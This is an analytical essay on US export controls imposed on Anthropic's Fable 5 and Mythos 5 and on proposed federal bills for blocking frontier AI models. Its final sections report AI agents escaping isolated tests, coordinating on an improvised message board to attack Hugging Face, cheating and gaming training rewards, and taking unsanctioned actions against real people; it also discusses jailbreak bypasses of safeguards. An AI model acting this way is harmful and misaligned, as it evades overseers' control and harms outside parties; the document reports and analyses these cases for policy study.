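In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Outsiders had to infer the standard from the regulation he cited and from officials' remarks, which did not agree.

The regulation concerns who might obtain the model. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, instead blamed the safeguards. He wrote on X that Amazon's discovery allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the government then acted reluctantly, and Fortune (2026) also reports his account. An unnamed official cited capability, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had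 set.

Concern about who could use the models fits the order of events best. Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, but only for organisations on a list. Fable, which anyone could use, came back only after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. A flaw in Fable's safeguards can't explain the ban on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer of them. If capability was the problem, better safeguards should not have been enough to lift the ban on Fable, because the underlying model had not changed.

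Anthropic denied that the flaw mattered much. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before release. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

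Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. It adds that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

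These results don't fully address the government's concern. A bypass that produces something harmless can still be a bad sign if the model behind the safeguards is far more capable than its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too risky to release publicly. If people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, Fable might be nearly as dangerous. So it matters whether the bypass would also have worked on the requests the safeguards were mainly meant to stop. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. The government published no test results showing otherwise.

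Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments came from another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear why the old ones were unacceptable on 12 June. Outsiders can't check, because officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

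### What Anthropic had to prove

Once the letter arrived, Anthropic had to get a licence or persuade Lutnick to change his mind before it could serve foreign nationals. Commerce had to do much less to impose the licence requirement. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw. The FDA, by contrast, must normally offer a drug company a hearing before it withdraws an approval over problems at a factory.

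On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for lifting the controls. Their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asked whether the Commerce Department had judged all models by the same standard. The members noted that the provision on emerging technology requires an interagency process and public notice, and asked whether the department had met those requirements. Kessler later answered that no interagency review was required.

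Lutnick explained little more in his second letter. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the approved users of Mythos 5, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He also reserved the right to change the list of users at any time.

The clearest change to Fable was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says that it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments before the controls ended. In its own post, the company promised to:

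- give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- report significant bypasses quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common industry standard.

Most of these promises concern how Anthropic will handle later models and bypasses, and did little to make Fable safer on the day it returned. They improve a safety process that the government had complained about informally but never formally found deficient. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by moving to fix or pause access. Because this criticism of the company's incident response was not a stated ground for the order, Anthropic could not formally contest it or know what would resolve it.

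Although no law required government approval, Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### How the government treated OpenAI

The government also restrained OpenAI, but less severely than Anthropic, whose customers lost a product they were already using. Officials reviewed OpenAI's new model before release, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says the model's rollout was delayed, reportedly at the White House's request.

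That difference could have a legitimate explanation. OpenAI accepted limits before launch, and the official who spoke to Axios claimed that only Mythos had reached the dangerous level. But Rozenshtein noted in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. He also noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court. This doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite, but nobody outside the government can rule that out without published measurements of the rival models.

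### The case against the directive, and for it

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* objects that the government acted ad hoc, with no binding framework and no process that others could follow. It especially criticizes the effect on allied governments, many of which were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems and lost it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

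Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI models but thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic was worse. It argues that a regulator created by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and warns that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's experience is a poor example of that danger, since the company says it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before release, but it suggests that taking part may not protect a company either.

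Anthropic complied with the directive but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier models, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass. The company does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. Amodei had proposed one in an essay two days before the letter arrived.

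The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and if the flaw had been serious, attackers could have used it during a month of hearings. Publishing the details could also have taught others the technique. These are good reasons for a temporary order and for secrecy about the method. They don't justify withholding the standard of risk or the conclusions of the government's tests after Anthropic had blocked the technique.

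Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary route. (The pending FRONTIER Act has a clause that would make its own procedure exclusive.)

### Blocking a model without a procedure

A power to restrict a particular model lets a regulator act against a dangerous model from a careful developer, which neither the one-step nor the two-step test allows. Anthropic had arranged extensive outside testing of Fable, so a regulator that first had to prove a process deficiency might have had no case on 12 June. The directive also did not cover the company's other models. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, whereas a finding against Anthropic's whole safety process might have put it at risk too.

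But the government can use such a power only after someone has discovered a danger. In this case, Amazon looked for one and reported its findings. The directive did not require anyone to test the next model, and a developer that tests less, or shares less with outsiders, gives the government less evidence to act on.

Export law was also a poor fit for the danger that officials described, because it covered only foreign nationals. Americans who might have misused Fable lost access only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality.

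Requiring a regulator to identify a danger in a particular model should protect developers from arbitrary decisions, and this is the main reason a two-step test appeals to industry. The requirement gave Anthropic little protection because Commerce did not have to show its evidence to anyone independent before acting. Commonwealth Edison had a better chance to respond when the licensing board denied it a licence to operate Byron, although the board had not found the reactor dangerous. The company had the board's reasons in writing, knew which doubt it had to remove, and could present its evidence at a hearing.

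## US bills and proposals on blocking frontier models

The US proposals in circulation by December 2026 differ on what would justify blocking an AI model. Under one, a rushed evaluation could be enough. Others require a finding that a particular model is dangerous, or apply only after an incident.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly as advice to the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months,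 and an independent evaluator would review it.

Anthropic recommends fines for skipping these duties under any system. It is less definite about blocking models, where it sees "much room for debate" and offers options that a legislature could combine. In one option, an agency would review the developer's and evaluator's reports and look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports, system cards (reports on newly released models) or independent evaluations.
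- The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed and with their safeguards on, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The only ground that concerns danger is a finding of significant risk. The others are process deficiencies, such as giving an evaluator too little time, and the evaluator's four days with model A would clearly be too little.

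The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. In Anthropic's proposal, fines are for deploying models with "inadequately mitigated risks", and restrictions on existing models may go only as far as needed to reduce catastrophic risks. The bar on further models has no wording that ties it to risk. Under this one-step test, an agency could hold back a model because the last evaluation was too short, even if nobody had shown the model to be dangerous.

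The framework sets no threshold for how serious a procedural failure must be. A missing risk report would be grounds for a bar even if the developer had completed all the testing. The developer could end that bar in an afternoon by publishing the report, while repeating an evaluation that was too short might take weeks.

Anthropic also lists safeguards against overreach, including "cabined discretion", under which the agency could act only on the listed violations and not on its own assessment of risk. An official who disliked a company could not act against it just by declaring its model dangerous. The agency could still establish most procedural failures itself, by checking whether a report exists or how many days the evaluator had.

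The drawback is that evidence of danger has to come from the developer or its evaluator. If both miss a danger and an outsider finds it, the agency can't use the discovery until one of them confirms it. Amazon's June report on Fable 5 would not have been enough by itself. The safeguard also gives developers a reason to hire evaluators who find little. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

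The framework also proposes that a government agency eventually be able to evaluate models itself. If the same agency evaluated models and enforced the rules, its own finding of significant risk could become one of the listed violations, and the safeguard would achieve little. A legislature could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate agencies.

### The draft bill of October 2026

By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a much narrower power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The reported list omits automated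 research, one of the four dangers in the June framework.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. Neither it nor any other federal department or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

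On this account, danger is the draft's only ground for blocking a model. An inadequate evaluation would not count as a ground, and the government would not have to prove a process deficiency before acting against a dangerous model, so the draft uses neither a one-step nor a two-step test.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That is fair about the judge's role, because the framework offered court enforcement as one of its safeguards, but less fair about the ground for blocking. The June option required only a "significant" risk, and Anthropic mentioned imminent risk as a reason to allow temporary measures before a court had ruled. The October draft allowed suspension only if the risk was imminent.

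The draft would also override certain state laws, such as California's. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should do this only if the federal system at least matched the strongest measures in the framework. The draft does not seem to meet that condition, because it gives no power to hold back models after a failed evaluation. Anthropic could reply that it had proposed that power only as an option.

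Requiring a judge's order would protect a developer by giving it an independent hearing before it lost its product, a hearing Anthropic did not get in June. But the Commerce Department would need evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, and that evidence is hardest to get from a careless developer.

Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, CNA reports, but he considered it "weaker" than the House's FRONTIER Act. The reported terms support his view. The draft and the act use the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage, but the act would let the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court later. It also covers more kinds of harm, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some crimes that a model commits without meaningful human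 oversight.

### Audits and evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill deals with deficient safety processes in sections 4 and 5 and with dangerous models in section 8.

A developer's duties would depend on its size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least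 $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed independent verification organisation as well.

The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the safety process is good enough. The organisation requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than one of little use.

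Section 4(k) of the Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is the Act's clearest ban on releasing a model over a procedural failure, but it has little to do with safety, because the statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year.

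### Does failing an evaluation break the law?

If a verification organisation reported that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommendations. The organisation would then have a week to say whether that would be enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system. These steps alone do not settle whether a developer would be breaking the law if the organisation found its plans inadequate.

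Probably not. Section 5(p)(2) lists the violations that lead to fines, and they are mostly failures to cooperate, such as not hiring an evaluator, denying it access or not responding to its report. Inadequate mitigation is not on the list. (The list does include breaches of subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and so gives a developer nothing to violate. The drafters may have meant subsection (l), on keeping records.)

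Some evidence supports the opposite reading. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations", and section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". But those words appear in a list of rules about licensing evaluators, so the corrective action may be the evaluator's. Section 3 also lets an evaluator keep its licence after a model it verified proves inadequate, if it had recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them, but the Act has no matching penalty for the developer.

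The Under Secretary could try to close this gap with a rule requiring developers to make the corrections. A developer fined under such a rule would argue that Congress listed the violations and did not include failure to make corrections.

After a failed evaluation, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It could face a fine if it materially misrepresented its plans. The Under Secretary could also require another assessment, but none of these measures would keep the model off the market.

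### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary can act even if the developer's safety processes are not deficient, and a deficiency alone is not sufficient grounds.

Deficient safety processes can still be part of the case for an order, because the finding concerns what the developer is doing with the model as well as what the model can do. If a developer kept a model that could design pathogens on a badly protected server, the secretary could base an order on the poor security. The order would have to describe the "acts, practices, or circumstances" behind the risk, and it could apply only while specified safeguards were missing. The secretary would also have to connect the poor security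 to that model.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the deaths could be years away. A model that gives real help with biological weapons might therefore qualify on the day of its release. A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" nearly meaningless, because almost every material risk is a present one. That is a good argument, since courts try to give every word in a statute some effect.

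The secretary would start with a provisional order and could then replace it with a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons, while a provisional order is in force |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable each time on a new finding |
| Developer's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | The developer may first ask for a hearing on the provisional order |
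| Main route of challenge | Hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and would bear the burden of proof, whereas a drug company seeking approval bears that burden itself. But the secretary would need only "adequate evidence", which the Act does not define, and could choose the hearing officer. A court could overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

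Under the Act, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer's product could therefore be banned for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls on Fable 5 lasted, without a judge examining the evidence. The secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. The secretary would also have to rescind an order once the developer had met the conditions in it or the imminent risk had passed, and rule within 14 days on any application to lift it.

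Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

### Modified and derived models

Unless it provides otherwise, an emergency order also covers any model the developer makes by changing the suspended model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It extends to later models that learned in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The secretary would not need a separate finding about any of them.

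The rule makes sense for a lightly modified copy, which probably keeps the dangerous ability. Without it, a developer could escape an order by making a small change and renaming the model. It is harder to justify for a small customer service model that learned to write polite replies from the suspended model's answers, though the developer could apply to have the order lifted for that model.

The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. An unrelated company that had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

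These provisions link models by their weights and training, whereas the argument about models A and B links them by the developer's habits. If the secretary suspended A when B was already finished and shared none of A's weights, the order would not cover B, no matter how badly the developer had tested both.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8(l) makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

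The clause is meant to prevent the government from bypassing the hearing, the time limits and the court, but it applies only to actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who claimed that a model might kill 30 people, or might help a foreign army, would be relying on a different ground. If another statute allowed the restriction, as the Commerce Department believed export law did in June, the government might be able to proceed without any of section 8's protections, even though the accusation would be less serious than those the clause covers.

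### Could an injunction stop a release?

A court may also be able to delay a model under the Act by ordering a large developer to follow its own framework. Section 4(a) requires the developer to comply with that framework, which must explain how it decides whether to deploy a model. Section 4(j)(2) lets the Attorney General seek an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section".

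Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside evaluators six weeks with the final version of every model, but is about to release one after giving them four days. A court could order the developer to keep its promise, which would delay the release by more than five weeks. The Attorney General would not have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk.

The sponsors seem to have wanted at least some power of this kind. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the legislation, under which large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks or face "civil penalties and injunctions". The sponsors may not have expected an injunction to stop a release, however, because a court might instead order the developer to publish a missing document or finish the evaluation after release.

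The exclusivity clause would not obviously block the lawsuit, because the suit is based on a broken promise rather than an imminent catastrophe. The clause also binds only federal officials, so state attorneys general who had signed up to receive reports could bring the same kind of suit under section 4.

Persuading a judge is the harder problem. Courts normally require evidence of irreparable harm before they grant an injunction. Section 8(m) removes that requirement for lawsuits that enforce an emergency order, but section 4 has no similar provision. A judge might therefore ask what harm an early release would do, and the Attorney General would have to connect the short evaluation to a danger, much as a two-step test would require. If the government offered evidence of an imminent catastrophe, the developer could argue that the suit was in effect an emergency order, which only section 8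 allows.

The developer also writes the promise, so it could shorten the promised evaluation from six weeks to four days just before the release and publish a justification up to 30 days later. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting a minimum length for evaluations in the rules on frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the minimum requirements in these rules as binding on developers. Section 4(a) does not expressly make them binding, but the rules would have little purpose otherwise.

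An injunction could probably stop a release without an emergency order, but only if the framework contained a clear promise and the developer had not changed it in time.

### Other triggers: taking part in tests, and incidents

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would instead bar a developer from deploying an advanced AI system unless it took part in a federal testing programme and supplied the information the government asked for. Because the condition is only cooperation, a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests, and a harmless model would stay off the market if its developer refused to join. A regulator with a separate power to act on danger could still use the test results as evidence.

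Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown only after such an incident, and would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

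A regulator that acts on an incident would have concrete evidence, so it would not have to predict what a model might do or argue about whether a weak evaluation matters. But it would have to wait until something had gone wrong.

The bill might also not have covered the incident that preceded it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that began during a structured test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Even if the incident counted as outside testing once the agents reached another company's servers, the model was still unreleased.

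The revenue threshold has a similar problem. A company that offers a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. If the department counted each new model as a separate system, a new model would be exempt when the least is known about it.

The two House bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, no other law authorises an official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without adding such a reference, Homeland Security might lose its shutdown power in the most dangerous cases.

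Senate negotiators have discussed giving the government the power to block unsafe models, Stan reports. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The negotiators have also discussed a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. No text had appeared by mid-September, and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

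Much depends on how the negotiators connect the two parts. If the government could block a model only by showing that it was itself unsafe, a careless developer might face only a penalty for breaching its duty. If a breach of the duty were enough to call the model unsafe, the Senate would have adopted something close to a one-step test.

| Proposal | What could allow the government to block a model | Who decides |
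|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, agency review option | Missing reports, a poor or rushed evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | An agency, or a court if lawmakers choose that safeguard |
| Anthropic's October draft, as reported | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | A federal judge |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary, with later court review |
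| FRONTIER Act, section 4, on one reading | A breach of the developer's own framework | A court |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Refusal to take part in testing | The ban applies automatically |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security |
| Senate draft, as reported | A judgement that the model is unsafe | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |

### State laws and the federal bill

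The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly regulate processes, by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Of the three, only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's law relies on civil penalties and has no procedure for suspending a model.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause was aimed at. The audit provision also covers requirements that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" before releasing a model. A state could not, for example, require every frontier model to pass an outside safety audit before release.

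A state law that let an official suspend a dangerous model might survive, because suspension isn't one of the three areas and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. The developer would argue that no state could use this power without demanding test results or an outside evaluation, which the Act would prohibit. So a state might still be able to suspend a dangerous model but lose most of its ways of finding out that a model is dangerous.

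Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected on 1 December to a provision that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the sponsors' June draft, but H.R. 9925 as introduced has no end date, so his objection applies to it even more strongly.

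Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same audience that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules. That argument is stronger for report formats than for blocking, because two states can easily require incompatible forms, while one state's block on a dangerous model does not conflict with a company's obligations elsewhere. The company would still have to work out which users were in that state, or withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June.

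### After the November 2026 elections

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a package of AI bills might reach a floor vote in December. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Senate talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

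The Democrats will control the House from January. On 18 November they elected Lieu as their caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their House leadership. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and he wants the AI Kill Switch Act to pass before this Congress ends in early January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would now set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. By the end of November there was no revised text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

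A federal minimum could matter as much for blocking models as any change to section 8, because it might leave California or New York free to add a one-step rule barring developers from releasing a new model until they had corrected a deficient evaluation. The federal government would still need to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an emergency order.

But someone would have to decide whether a state law was "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises this difficulty. A state might require that evaluators get eight weeks with each model but let the developer choose and pay them. If federal law required a licensed evaluator but set no minimum time, the state rule would be stricter on time but weaker on independence. Unless the revised bill explains how to compare the two, a court would have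 to decide how.

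## Whether a deficient process shows that a particular model is dangerous

A one-step test lets a regulator block model B because the developer's safety process is deficient. As a protective measure, this makes sense only if a deficient process raises the chance that B is dangerous by enough to justify keeping it off the market. The size of that increase is an empirical question, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence.

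### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of new frontier models have a serious flaw. A sound process misses 10% of these flaws, and a deficient one misses 60%. The chance of releasing a flawed model is then 0.2% (2% × 10%) for a developer with a sound process and 1.2% (2% × 60%) for a developer with a deficient one.

The regulator's lawyer will stress that the deficiency makes a flawed release six times as likely, and the developer's lawyer will answer that in 98.8% of cases there would have been no flawed release to prevent. Both are right, and which figure matters more depends on how much damage a flaw would do. If a flaw would do $10 billion of damage, making the developer repeat its tests properly lowers the expected damage from $120 million to $20 million, so a delay is worthwhile if it costs less than $100 million. If a flaw would do $50 million of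 damage, a delay is worthwhile only if it costs less than $500,000.

The 2% rate of flawed models matters as much as the miss rates. That rate would be close to zero for models too weak to do serious harm, so even a very bad process would add little risk. A careless developer might create more flaws as well as miss more of them. If 6% of its models were flawed, its chance of releasing a flawed model would be 3.6%, 18 times the careful developer's.

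Suppose the careless developer has five models, each with a 1.2% chance of a missed flaw. The table compares the case where flaws arise independently with the case where a single shared cause makes all five models fail together.

| | Independent flaws | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model is flawed | About 6% (1 − 0.988^5) | 1.2% |
| Number of flawed models, if there are any | Almost always one | Five |
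| Average number of flawed models | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Chance that B is flawed once A proves to be | 1.2% | 100% |

Finding a flaw in model A gives the regulator no new evidence about model B if the two models' flaws are independent, but it establishes that B is flawed too if they share a cause. A real developer's models fall between these cases because they share some controls and training methods but not others. The regulator therefore needs to know what caused a flaw. Nobody seems to have measured how often frontier models from the same developer share flaws, although the reinspection of the Byron nuclear plant produced a few comparable figures for welds.

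### What failed at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a hacking test to measure their full ability, and agents it meant to keep isolated found ways to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

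Much of the failure was in controls that served many models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through a software service that the company's research systems shared. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

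Staff had also noticed parts of the problem. In late May, one team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that on 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company closed some of the gaps and resumed testing within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

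Any model that OpenAI tested in the same environment could have used these gaps, and more than one did, as one would expect if the incidents had a shared cause. An internal research model drove the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was selling a version of that model with more safeguards. On 19 July, agents running a third model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of an internal system.

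The research model's own traits mattered too. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and gave it a test in which no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A model that gave up sooner might never have looked for a way out. Some agents read the board and declined to join, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of those active on it during the main attack took part.

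A trait found in one model may come from a training method that other models share. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of them. It also found rare cases of improvised communication between agents in the training of some of its other models. The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models and employs two of the three outside investigators, wants independent inquiries to examine whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answer would help a regulator decide whether a finding about model A also applies to model B.

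Most of the evidence so far about OpenAI's process comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on its premises, and their assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI's admissions are credible because it had little reason to invent failures, but nobody independent has checked that they are complete.

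A failure in research does not by itself show that a product is dangerous. OpenAI found in a later experiment that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. If that result holds up, the July failures are strong evidence of danger inside the company but much weaker evidence that its products are dangerous. A ban on sales would not have contained the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

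### Tests with a route to the internet

The three breaches by Anthropic's models also came from a fault in a shared control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that the misconfigured test environment belonged to a third party. Such a misconfiguration puts outsiders at risk from any capable model tested there, and correcting it reduces the risk from all of them. The misconfiguration is a serious process deficiency, but it doesn't show that any of the models is unsafe in ordinary use.

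The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, has had similar trouble. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage.

On 28 July, AISI ran a test in which it deliberately enabled live internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. If a specialist government tester can have such accidents, one accident is not a reliable sign that a developer is careless.

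In 112 runs of that test, the agents took no unsanctioned action. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for 2 of the 19 events AISI identified, and another company's models for the rest. These counts don't show which model was more likely to misbehave, because that also depends on how many runs each model had.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it kept selling

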